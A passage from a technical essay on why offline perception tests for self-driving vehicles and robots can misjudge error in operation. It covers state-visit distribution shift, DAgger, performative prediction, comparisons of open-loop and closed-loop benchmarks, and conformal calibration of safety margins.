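To prove that a vehicle's motion kept its sensors misleading, investigators would need a log of both the system's estimates and the true states, starting well before the accident. They could then check whether the error stayed the same while the vehicle remained in one state and ended when it left. The log from Air France 447 comes closest, because the recorder stored the aircraft's attitude and ground speed as well as the measured airspeeds. But it did not store the speed displayed to the pilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying. The BEA could only partly reconstruct this speed for the first 40 seconds or so. It recommended that regulators require recording of the right-hand displays and consider requiring recording of airspeed and motion data from every source.

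The published accounts of Mountain View describe the lines Autopilot tracked, but do not compare the car's estimated position with its true position over time. For FSD, even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify crashes because of limits in its data and labelling, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

Proving this would also require rerunning events from the same state with a different controller. The BEA did this for the start of the Air France emergency by simulating the flight without pilot inputs. The simulated aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little, which confirms that the pilot's inputs caused the climb. The simulation had to end at 2:10:54 because the aerodynamic model was valid only for conditions covered by flight tests. That was 51 seconds before the stall silenced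 the warning, so the simulation could not show whether a pilot who ignored the silence would have recovered.

The Mountain View accident would be easier to rerun. Engineers could paint a long gore on a test track with no barrier, start the car in the middle of it, push the car slightly to one side and record whether the same software steered it back. They could then repeat the test with a different steering law, or with one of the lines covered, as Chakraborty and Bansal did with the side marking on their simulated runway.

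Accident files also omit vehicles that recovered without crashing. A car that follows the wrong lines for a minute and returns to its lane at the next bend produces no crash report, so these files cannot show how often vehicles enter such states or how long they usually stay there.

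## Why a perception test does not measure error in operation

The images in perception test sets come mostly from runs that went well, unlike accident files, which contain only runs that went wrong. A network's score on these images can differ from its error rate in operation, and how much it can differ depends on where the vehicle spends its time.

### Two averages of the same errors

Divide the possible states into small cells. The loss is a number that scores one estimate. In this section it is 1 if the estimate is wrong by more than a metre and 0 otherwise, unless stated differently, so an average loss is an error rate. Let ℓ(x) be the average loss on images from cell x, D(x) the share of test images that come from that cell, and d(x) the share of time the vehicle spends there. Then

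test error = Σ D(x) ℓ(x)

operating error = Σ d(x) ℓ(x)

Both formulas average the same losses, but with different weights. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "closed-loop distribution shift" for the change in visited states when perception and a planner run together. The specific name matters because researchers use "distributional shift" for several different things, as Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. Here the environment stays the same, so only the weights change. If the engineers tested in sunshine and the vehicle then drove in fog, ℓ would change too.

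The state-visit distribution d depends on both the controller and the perception map, so replacing either one changes it. In the earlier painted-stripe example, network R misreads the stripe 6 m to the right of the centreline, and at a gain of 0.1 it leaves 25% of vehicles there. Engineers record runs of 1,000 steps with R and use the images to test a new network, L. L reads the right side correctly but makes the mirror-image mistake at a stripe 6 m to the left. R's vehicles cross the left band in at most four images, so only about 0.07% of the recorded images come from that band. On this log, L's error rate is 0.07%, compared with about 25% for R. In operation, L is no better than R, because it leaves 25% of vehicles at the left stripe.

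### Three relations between the two errors

The total variation distance TV(d, D) is the largest difference between the shares that the two distributions give to any set of cells. If no loss exceeds ℓmax, then

operating error − test error = Σ (d(x) − D(x)) ℓ(x) ≤ ℓmax × TV(d, D)

Cells that the vehicle visits less often than the test does can only reduce this sum. Over the remaining cells, the differences d(x) − D(x) add up to at most the total variation distance, and each loss is at most ℓmax.

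Multiplying and dividing by D gives another form:

operating error = Σ D(x) × (d(x)/D(x)) × ℓ(x) ≤ C × test error

where C is the largest value of d(x)/D(x) in any cell. The expression in the middle is exact, so an engineer who knows both distributions could weight each test image by d/D and calculate the operating error. This works only if D is above zero in every cell the vehicle visits. If the vehicle visits a cell that has no test images, the ratio there is infinite, and no weight can replace a loss that nobody measured.

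Suppose a network misreads every image from one region and no others. The region supplies 0.1% of the test images, so the test error is 0.1%. If the vehicle spends 30% of its time in the region, the operating error is 30%, and C is 300. Both bounds are exact if the vehicle divides the rest of its time in the same proportions as the test. The total variation distance is then 29.9%, which equals the gap between the two errors. The vehicle can spend 30% of its time in the region even if it rarely enters. If each visit lasts 100 steps on average, as it does when the chance of staying is 99% at each step, the vehicle needs to enter only once every 333 steps on average.

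A second network, whose errors are scattered, misreads 1% of images in every cell.

| Network | Test error | Time in the region | Operating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 1% | any share | 1% |
| Concentrated errors | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Concentrated errors | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Concentrated errors | 0.1% | 30% | 30% |

The concentrated network scores ten times better on the test, but it has the higher error rate in operation once the vehicle spends more than 1% of its time in the region. Error rates don't show which network is safer, though. In Dean and Recht's unstable system, a single misread state was enough to cause a failure, so scattered errors can also be dangerous if they are large.

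Small changes at each step can add up to a large change in d. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) gives a bound for a fixed policy in an environment that changes slightly. If the next-state probabilities from every state change by at most ε in total variation, d changes by at most εγ/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.1% per step can change d by up to 9.9%. Replacing a network also changes the next-state probabilities, so the same bound applies. The bound is useful only when wind or noise spreads out the possible next states, because without them, moving the next state by a millimetre counts as a change of 100%.

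### How many images a test needs

If each test image independently has a 0.1% chance of coming from the misread region, a test of n images contains no image from it with probability 0.999^n. This probability falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so a test needs about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of including the region.

Video frames are not independent. At ten images per second, 3,000 images are five minutes of driving. If the test vehicle takes a second to cross the region, each crossing produces ten consecutive images, and crossings occur once per 10,000 images on average. Five minutes of video then has about a 26% chance of containing a crossing, and it takes about 50 minutes to reach a 95% chance.

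If a test on 3,000 independent images finds no errors, it rules out a test error above 0.1% at 95% confidence, but the operating error could still be as high as 30% if C is 300. To show with the same confidence that the operating error is at most 1%, the engineer would need about 90,000 images without an error and would have to know that C is no higher than 300.

Reweighting a small test gives an unreliable estimate of operating error. A test of 3,000 images contains an average of three from the region, and each adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The true error is 30%, but about one test in five would give 10% or less, and nearly as many would give 50% or more.

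*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) raises the estimated ratios to a power between 0 and 1 to limit the largest weights. This reduces the scatter but no longer gives the exact average. The paper also describes a "chicken-or-egg problem": reweighting requires d, but d depends on the policy the engineer is still training. Its method runs each version of the policy in a simulator to see where it goes, adjusts the weights on the recorded expert data, and trains again.

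### How copied behaviour goes wrong

Much of this theory comes from research in imitation learning, where the test error corresponds to a policy's error rate ε on the expert's states. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the gap between the expert's performance and the policy's in operation can grow with the square of the number of steps T. At each step, the policy has roughly an ε chance of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it to states the expert never visited, where it could be wrong at every remaining step. Because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and affect up to T steps, the gap is at most T²ε.

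For example, suppose a policy has an offline error rate of 0.1% per step and never recovers from its first mistake. Multiplying that rate by 100 steps gives 0.1 wrong steps per run, but the expected number is 4.9. In a run of 200 steps, it is 18.8, almost four times as many.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models a more gradual decline, in which each mistake raises the error rate by a fixed amount until it reaches 100%. If the rate starts at 1% and rises by 11 percentage points each time, it reaches 100% after nine mistakes. The first mistake takes 100 steps on average, and the other eight together take only about 24. The model is pessimistic in that the error rate never falls.

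The system can also get stuck without staying in the same place. Spencer and colleagues describe a car whose policy receives its previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the policy learns to repeat its last action. If it brakes by mistake, that action becomes the next input, and the car keeps braking.

The T² bound counts each action as either matching the expert's or not. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't suit continuous actions. A learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so the error rate ε would be close to 100%. As described earlier, errors in systems with continuous actions can grow exponentially.

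The gap is not always large. Spencer and colleagues prove that if C is finite, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, although it is also proportional to C. They tested plain copying on seven standard simulated tasks, using 25 expert runs for each, and the copy performed within the expert's margin of error in nearly every task. They attribute this to the policies being able to represent the expert's behaviour almost perfectly, and they conclude that these benchmarks don't reproduce the errors that compound in real driving.

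The same ratio matters for software agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. *GUI-Libra* (2026) argues that when the ratio is large, an agent can match recorded actions more closely while its success in live use stagnates or falls. Tests against recorded actions have another flaw, because a recording contains one action per screen even if several would work. A lane-offset test doesn't have this flaw, since each image has one correct offset.

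### Collecting data where the learner goes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first drives, and a policy learns from the recording. The policy then drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state it reaches. DAgger adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on all of them, and repeats. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

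Let ε* be the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected data. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one trained policy is guaranteed to have an error rate, in the states it visits itself, of at most ε* plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. The extra penalty is then about uTε*, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the extra penalty can again grow quadratically with T. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss (one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) or another learner with a similar guarantee, and neural network training generally has neither.

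Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A simple linear policy steered from images shrunk to 25 × 19 pixels. Training on more laps by the human expert didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training, and never after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies at random, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

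In the second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no images of Mario standing right next to one. The copied policy often walked up to an obstacle and got stuck there. With DAgger, the policy reached these positions during training, received the correct action and learned to get free. But getting stuck also filled the early data with near-identical examples. Letting the expert control some of the steps in early rounds made the data more varied and slightly increased the average distance, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long.

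For a perception map, the label is the vehicle's true position instead of an action, so a simulator or a precise positioning system can supply it without a human expert. Collecting data on a real vehicle is difficult because a poor network has to steer during collection. Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the taxiing network in a way that resembles a single round of DAgger. A second round could have recorded the new network's own failures.

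### When deploying a model changes its data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the same circularity outside robotics. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper treats the data distribution as a function of the model, written here as d(θ) for a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss under d(θ), which for a perception map is the operating error.

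A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it produces itself. The stable and optimal models can differ. Suppose a model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and making this prediction changes the true probability to 0.7 + 0.2θ. Starting from θ = 0.2, repeated retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model correctly predicts 0.75, and its average squared error is 0.188. At θ = 1/3, it predicts 0.83 when the true probability is 0.77, but its average squared error is only 0.183 because the coin has become more predictable. A perception map could similarly reduce its operating error through a bias that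 steers the vehicle to places where the map is more accurate.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

ε limits how far the distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.2 in the coin example. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

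A spurious equilibrium violates the condition on ε. At a gain of 0.1, every vehicle eventually passes through the stripe's band if the estimate there is too small by 4.9 m, but 25% of vehicles come to rest in the band if it is too small by 5.1 m. The jump occurs at exactly 5 m, so no finite ε satisfies the condition.

Retraining can then alternate between two faults. Suppose the network is too small to read both stripes well, so its errors on the left and right stripes always add up to 6 m. Network R has the whole error on the right. Engineers retrain it on its own log, minimising the average squared error. Nearly all the misread images come from the right, so the new network has an error of 2 cm there and 5.98 m on the left, and is practically network L. Retraining network L on its own log in the same way produces network R again.

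If the engineers combine the two logs, as DAgger does, the best compromise is a network that errs by 3 m at each stripe. It lets the vehicle pass through both bands and reach the centreline from every starting position. The network is stable because its own log contains both bands equally often. Yet it misreads 20% of test images spread evenly across the runway, while R misreads 10%.

Keeping all the old data also helps in more general settings. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers learners whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. For suitable losses, training on all past data, as DAgger does, gives such a learner. The paper shows that choosing at random among the models the learner produces is approximately stable, however deployment changes the data. This means that no single model would do much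 better on the data that results from using the mixture. A single stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute. But a stable mixture can still have a high error in operation, because every single model may also do badly on that data.

### What open-loop tests do well

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) note in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that open-loop tests are safe and inexpensive, but the scores in their study correlated poorly with simulated driving results. Chakraborty and Bansal's procedure can render and process about 260 images from chosen states in the six seconds that one simulated taxiing run takes. If the network misreads an image, the engineer has found a real fault, whether or not the vehicle would have reached the state shown.

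Engineers can also compare two networks on the same images and list every image that only the new one gets wrong. This is difficult in a closed loop, because the vehicles take different paths once the networks' estimates differ.

The choice of test images affects how much a test score can understate error in operation. In the stripe example, vehicles spend 25% of their time in the misread band. If the test is based mostly on ordinary driving and only 0.5% of its images come from the band, the ratio of the band's share of operating time to its share of test images is 50. Spreading the images evenly across the runway raises the band's share of the test to 10% and cuts the ratio to 2.5.

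A worst-case test avoids the ratio altogether. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so

operating error ≤ the largest ℓ(x) in any cell

whatever the controller and wherever it takes the vehicle. Dixit and colleagues use this idea to calibrate obstacle detection. They count a room as a failure if the detector misses part of an obstacle from any position, not just from positions on the robot's usual path. In practice they check a fixed sample of positions, which leaves gaps, like the grid of taxiing pictures.

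## Experiments comparing open-loop scores with closed-loop results

In theory, a network with an excellent open-loop score can still be wrong most of the time in operation. To find out how well such scores predict driving in practice, researchers score a group of models on recorded data, let each model drive in a simulator, and calculate the correlation between the two results. A correlation of 1 means that the models' driving results rise exactly in line with their open-loop scores, and 0 means that there is no such trend. (Some scores fall as models improve, which makes the correlation negative, so researchers often report only its size.)

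A high correlation shows that models with better test scores also tend to drive better, but their errors could still be more common on the road than in the test. If every network made thirty times as many errors on the road as in the test, the correlation between the two error rates would still be 1.

### Steering networks

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer a car from camera images in the CARLA simulator. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data. The open-loop score was the mean squared difference between a network's steering angle and an automated expert's. The closed-loop score was the share of 25 trips that the network completed in a town and weather absent from its training data.

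The correlation between open-loop scores and closed-loop results was only 0.39 in the usual test, which used images from a forward-facing camera on the expert's own drives. It rose to 0.54 when random disturbances pushed the expert off course during the recording, and to 0.77 when the test included images from two more cameras, pointing 30° to the left and right. A side camera takes roughly the picture that the front camera would take if the car had turned 30° off course, so adding these images tests headings that the expert avoids.

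These comparisons used the same error formula and driving results, which suggests that the added views raised the correlation. But before calculating each correlation, Codevilla and colleagues discarded the half of the models with the worst open-loop scores. Changing the test images can change which models are discarded, so part of the rise could come from comparing different models.

Changing the formula also raised the correlation with driving success. On the original images, the correlation was 0.61 for the average absolute error and 0.65 for a score that counted only confusions between left, straight and right. Adding up errors over consecutive images did not raise it further. This is surprising, because a lasting bias should do more harm than errors that cancel out. A possible reason is that the consecutive images all came from the expert's path, so they did not include errors that last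 because the car has drifted to a bad position.

Two of the networks had similar open-loop accuracy but drove very differently. One crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and the other completed most of its trips. The crashing network did make a large error in a turn during the recorded test, but the error was so brief that it barely changed the average.

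Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, found that large steering errors in open-loop tests always led to severe safety violations when the network drove. But the open-loop tests missed many other violations, so a good score was weak evidence of safety.

The group's earlier study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), used 50 random scenarios. A network passed the open-loop test if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. A low average error does not guarantee that a network will pass the closed-loop test. Suppose a car with 2.7 m between its axles is on a straight road, and its network always turns the front wheels 2.4° too far to the left. The car is a metre off centre after about 11 m. A second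 network, whose 2.4° errors alternate between left and right, passes the open-loop test with the same score but keeps the car close to the centre.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a replication by Andrea Stocco, Brian Pulfer and Paolo Tonella, using an improved method, found a closer relationship between open-loop and closed-loop tests. Stocco and colleagues have also studied whether simulated tests carry over to a physical car. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) uses the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car with a matching simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) cites a comparison in which three lane-keeping networks produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles on the physical car and in the simulator. This supports the simulator in general, but a distribution pools the steering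 angles from a whole drive, so it would look the same if an error moved from one bend to another.

### Object detectors

A steering network turns images directly into actions, so its score mixes perception with control. Schreier and colleagues studied perception separately by changing only the object detector, which uses laser measurements to draw a three-dimensional box around each vehicle and pedestrian. They trained eight types of detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 models. They tested every model with the same planner on the same 36 routes in the CARLA simulator, each about 1.5 km long with dense traffic. The simulator supplied the lane position and traffic-light states, so the only perception errors concerned other road users.

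The closed-loop results were the number of collisions and CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

| Open-loop metric | What it measures | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | Objects found, plus errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.85 | 0.91 |
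| Average precision | Objects found without false alarms | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average displacement error | How far detection errors move the whole planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average orientation similarity | Average precision weighted by accuracy of heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Final displacement error | How far detection errors move the end of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The main exception was giving nearby objects more weight in average precision, which raised the metric's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours defensive driving, which avoids collisions but completes less of the route.

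With 16 models, the ranking of the top metrics is uncertain. Even if the models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the highest correlation with the driving score would run from about 0.62 to 0.95. The models are not fully independent, because each type of detector appears twice.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.39 for steering networks, but they do not show that a shared set of recordings can replace driving. Schreier and colleagues calculated each detector's open-loop score from the log of its own drives. If a detector's errors took the car to places where the detector missed pedestrians, those places were also in its test data. In the notation of the previous section, the test distribution D equals the state-visit distribution d, so the study removes the effect of state shift and measures whether the metrics count the errors that affect driving. An ordinary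 benchmark scores all detectors on the same recordings, and the correlation between its scores and driving results could be lower.

The method also limits the time saved, because the drives had to be run first to produce the log. Calculating the metrics took about four minutes, compared with three days for one model's drives.

A metric designed around collisions can do better than the standard ones. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) requires that a predicted box cover the whole object from the car's point of view and be no farther away than the object. If a truck is 20 m ahead, standard metrics treat placing it at 22 m and placing it at 18 m alike, although the first error is dangerous and the second only makes the car brake early.

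*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several metrics with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. The correlation with collision rate was 0.70 for mean average precision, 0.81 for the nuScenes score, and 0.93 for an average of the nuScenes score and a score based on the two requirements. Some of the disagreement between open-loop scores and closed-loop results therefore comes from counting harmless and dangerous errors equally.

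### Weighting an error by its effect on the plan

Planner-centred metrics try to measure how much harm an error does in each scene. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on human driving. Given the objects around a car, the planner outputs a probability for each position the car might occupy over roughly the next four seconds. The metric, called PKL, runs the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compares the two outputs at each future time:

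PKL = Σ KL(plan with true objects, plan with detected objects)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In a simplified example, the planner can only brake or drive on, and it would brake for a car standing in the road ahead with a probability of 90%. If the detector misses that car and the probability of braking falls to 10%, the divergence is 1.76. If the detector misses a distant parked car and the probability changes from 10% to 12%, the divergence is 0.002, although average precision counts each error as one missed car.

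When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which PKL and standard metrics disagreed, people sided with PKL 79% of the time, but this measures agreement with human judgement, not driving results. Schreier and colleagues tested displacement errors, which, like PKL, compare plans made with and without detection errors. The displacement errors predicted collisions less well than average precision did. But they measure distances between paths rather than differences in probability, so this result does not settle how well PKL would predict collisions.

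*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) shows that PKL depends strongly on the situation. One detector had about the same average precision when the car was standing still (0.49) as when it was moving very slowly (0.51), but its PKL was about ten times as high when the car was moving (1.35 compared with 0.13). The detector's errors mattered much more when the car was moving.

With PKL, a detection error still cannot change later images. Philion and colleagues assume that no new observations arrive during the few seconds a plan covers. If a detection error would have moved the car half a metre to the left, PKL measures the change in the plan, but the next image still comes from the human driver's position. In the formula for test error, PKL changes the loss ℓ(x) but not the weights D(x), so images from a place where the vehicle can get stuck are still as rare in the average as in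 the recording.

### Complete driving systems

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from two benchmarks for systems that turn camera images into a planned path. In NAVSIM, which is open-loop, the system plans the next four seconds from real recorded images, and a simple simulation checks whether the plan causes a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Bench2Drive is closed-loop, and the system drives 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

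For the eight systems with complete data, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. An older open-loop metric, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, did not correlate significantly with driving across seven systems (0.36, p = 0.43). Open-loop tests therefore track driving much better when they check what a plan would lead to, even without rendering new images. However, the results come from different papers, so a system's two scores may not always belong to exactly the same version.

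The largest exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score in NAVSIM and ranked third overall there, but ranked fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is doubtful because they also say that the scoring rules they used for this comparison exclude those penalties from the driving score.

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran systems trained for NAVSIM in a closed-loop simulator and found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than the system's planned path. RAP, one of the systems with the strongest open-loop results, scored 52 out of 100 in eight-second drives, compared with 91 for the human driver. The weaker correlation fits the idea that errors build up as a system reaches positions its own actions led to, but interactions with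 other traffic also build up over time.

Zhao and colleagues raised RAP's score to 81 without retraining the whole system. They re-evaluated its candidate plans during the drive, kept the previous plan unless a new one was better, and adjusted its internal image features to suit the simulator. The re-evaluation assumes accurate knowledge of the map and of other vehicles' speeds, so some of the gain may come from information that RAP originally lacked.

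### Views from beside the recorded path

A test can include some of the missing states without running a full simulation. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) reconstruct recorded street scenes with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs that software can draw from a new viewpoint. Before testing any system, they render images from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. The positions are 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on each side, and 5 m apart along the road.

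The system first plans four seconds of driving from the real images. It then plans another four seconds from each rendered position, and the test gives the most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan ended:

weight = exp(−distance² / (2σ²)), with σ² = 0.1

A position 0.5 m from the end of the plan gets 29% of the weight given to a position exactly at the end, and a position 1 m away gets less than 1%. A system that drifts to the left is therefore scored mainly on images from the left. Each scene requires 13 plans on average, compared with 80 in the closed-loop simulator.

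Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners from additional starting positions and compared the scores with results from eight-second closed-loop drives. The correlation was 0.89, versus 0.83 when the tests used only the original starting point. Extending the one-stage test from four to eight seconds did not close this gap, so the improvement comes from the additional starting positions. The comparison supports the choice of starting states, but it does not test perception because the planners received the true positions of all objects instead of images.

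Cao and colleagues ran a separate experiment that did use images. They measured how well LTF, a driving system trained only on real images, mapped the surrounding road and vehicles and how well it planned.

| Images | Position | Perception score | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Recorded path | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered | Recorded path | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered | Around the recorded path | 36.9 | 44.2 |

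Rendering lowered the perception score by 8.4 points but barely affected planning. Moving the camera to new positions lowered the planning score by 16.8 points but barely changed the perception score. The perception score averages over everything in view, so it could have stayed about the same even if the new positions caused a few serious errors.

Some of the new positions are also harder to drive from. Cao and colleagues tested a planner given perfect information about its surroundings, and its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 98.8 to 90.6 at the rendered positions. LTF's score fell by a similar amount, from 79.5 to 70.2. Misreading unfamiliar views therefore cannot explain all of the fall in LTF's overall planning score.

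Cao and colleagues chose the 2 m limit without measuring the distance at which the images stop being reliable. They compared rendered images with real ones only along the recorded path, since no real images from beside it were available. LTF's stable perception score suggests that the rendered views stay usable on average within this range, but it does not show that they are correct at its edge. Cao and colleagues also removed starting positions that already broke a rule, such as those outside the drivable area. The vehicle in the painted-stripe example, 6 m from the centreline, would be well outside the range. The weights always add up to 1, so the test would score it on the nearest available view, about 4 m from its true position.

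Other simulators render a new image after every movement, so a system can continue to drift. *NeuroNCAP* reconstructs scenes from recorded drives and adds dangerous situations modelled on European car safety tests. Leading systems that did well in ordinary open-loop tests showed critical flaws in these situations. The two kinds of test differ in both feedback and difficulty, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the worse results. *HUGSIM* (2024) also runs closed-loop tests in reconstructed scenes. Zhao and colleagues warn that such simulators still produce visual artefacts.

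*DriveE2E* (2025) uses roadside sensors to record traffic at real intersections and rebuilds those intersections in CARLA. The virtual camera can therefore move freely instead of following one recorded path, but its images are computer graphics and may look less like the real street.

### State shift and other causes of disagreement

Open-loop scores can differ from closed-loop results because the vehicle reaches different states when it drives (state shift), because the metric ignores the consequences of errors, or because the simulator introduces errors that would not occur on a real road. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop metrics often penalise valid alternatives to the recorded action, a problem already mentioned for software agents. What each correlation can show about state shift depends on which states the open-loop test contained.

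| Study | Models | States in the open-loop test | Correlation with driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | 45 steering networks | Expert's path | 0.39 |
| | | Expert's path and side views | 0.77 |
| Schreier and colleagues | 16 object detectors | Each detector's own drives | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 driving systems | Human driver's path | 0.90 (ranks) |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 planners without perception | Human driver's path | 0.83 |
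| | | Human driver's path and nearby positions | 0.89 |

Correlations from different studies cannot be ranked against each other because the models and metrics differ, so the informative comparisons are within a study. Codevilla et al. and Cao et al. each added states to the open-loop evaluation while keeping the closed-loop results the same, and the correlation rose both times. These are the best tests of state shift, but neither isolates perception, because Codevilla et al.'s steering networks combine it with control and Cao et al.'s 83 planners have none. A direct test for perception would be to rescore Schreier et al.'s 16 detectors on one shared recording and measure how far the correlation falls.

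*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) also reduces state shift, by letting perception control only the brakes while a separate program steers and sets the target speed. The car therefore cannot drift sideways into unfamiliar views, although braking still changes where along the route it takes each image. The paper compares several perception pipelines that use the same detector, over 155 simulated routes with three runs each. Limiting perception to braking makes the pipelines easier to compare, but it excludes the sideways errors that can trap a vehicle in the wrong position.

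A common objection to closed-loop tests is that a network trained on real images may fail in a simulator only because the images look artificial. Zhao and colleagues found strong evidence for this. When they changed the appearance of the images but left the car's movements unchanged, planning became much worse. Adjusting the system's internal image features restored much of the lost performance. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop E2E Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists both errors in simulated sensor data and compounding errors as possible sources of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results.

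The objection does not explain the results of Codevilla and colleagues or Schreier and colleagues, whose models were trained on CARLA data and drove in CARLA. It also explains little of the drop in LTF's planning score, because rendered images from the recorded path lowered the score by only 1.3 points.

Rendered images are harder to validate at positions away from the original camera's path. The reconstruction has less information about surfaces that the camera hardly captured, so artefacts can grow as the virtual camera moves sideways. The simulator's errors then depend on the car's state, and they could keep a simulated car in a place that a real car would leave. To check this, researchers could drive the same street twice, along paths about 2 m apart, and reconstruct it from the first drive. They could then compare the network's estimates on real images from the second drive with its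 estimates on images rendered from the same positions.

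## Calibrating perception when the controller changes the data

If engineers know how far off the estimates could be, they can make the controller keep at least that distance from anything dangerous. Conformal prediction calculates such a bound from recorded errors, without needing a formula for them. It assumes that new data resemble the recorded data, which may no longer hold once the controller starts using the bound.

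### A bound from nine drives

Suppose an engineer records nine drives and notes the largest error in the estimated lane offset on each. Sorted, these errors are 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40 and 0.90 m. The engineer wants a bound that the largest error on the tenth drive has at most a 20% chance of exceeding.

If the tenth drive comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the eighth smallest recorded score only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10. The bound is therefore 0.40 m. For n recorded scores and an allowed failure probability ε, the bound is the score with rank

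k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

If k is larger than n, there is no finite bound. A finite bound with a failure probability of 5% requires at least 19 drives, so nine are too few.

The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that they would be just as likely in any other order. Scores from consecutive video frames usually aren't exchangeable, so each drive in the example contributes only one score.

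The 20% is an average over all the sets of nine drives the engineer might have recorded. About one set in five gives a bound so low that a new drive has more than a 30% chance of exceeding it. The engineer can choose a higher rank to guard against this.

### How using a bound can invalidate it

Suppose a robot keeps a margin of r metres around every obstacle it detects. A wider margin leads to longer detours, on which the robot views the furniture from less familiar angles. The bound that covers 90% of runs is then

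Q(r) = 0.3 + 0.25 r

The engineer calibrates with a controller that uses no margin and gets a bound of 0.30 m. When the controller uses that bound as its margin, the robot takes different paths, and covering 90% of runs requires 0.375 m. The 0.30 m bound was correct only for the controller without a margin.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that a calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. The system must keep its position x at or above 0. In the engineer's model, x changes at the rate u, where u is the command. In reality it changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a positive command lowers x instead of raising it. The original controller always sends the command −0.3, which moves the system away from the limit, and every run is safe.

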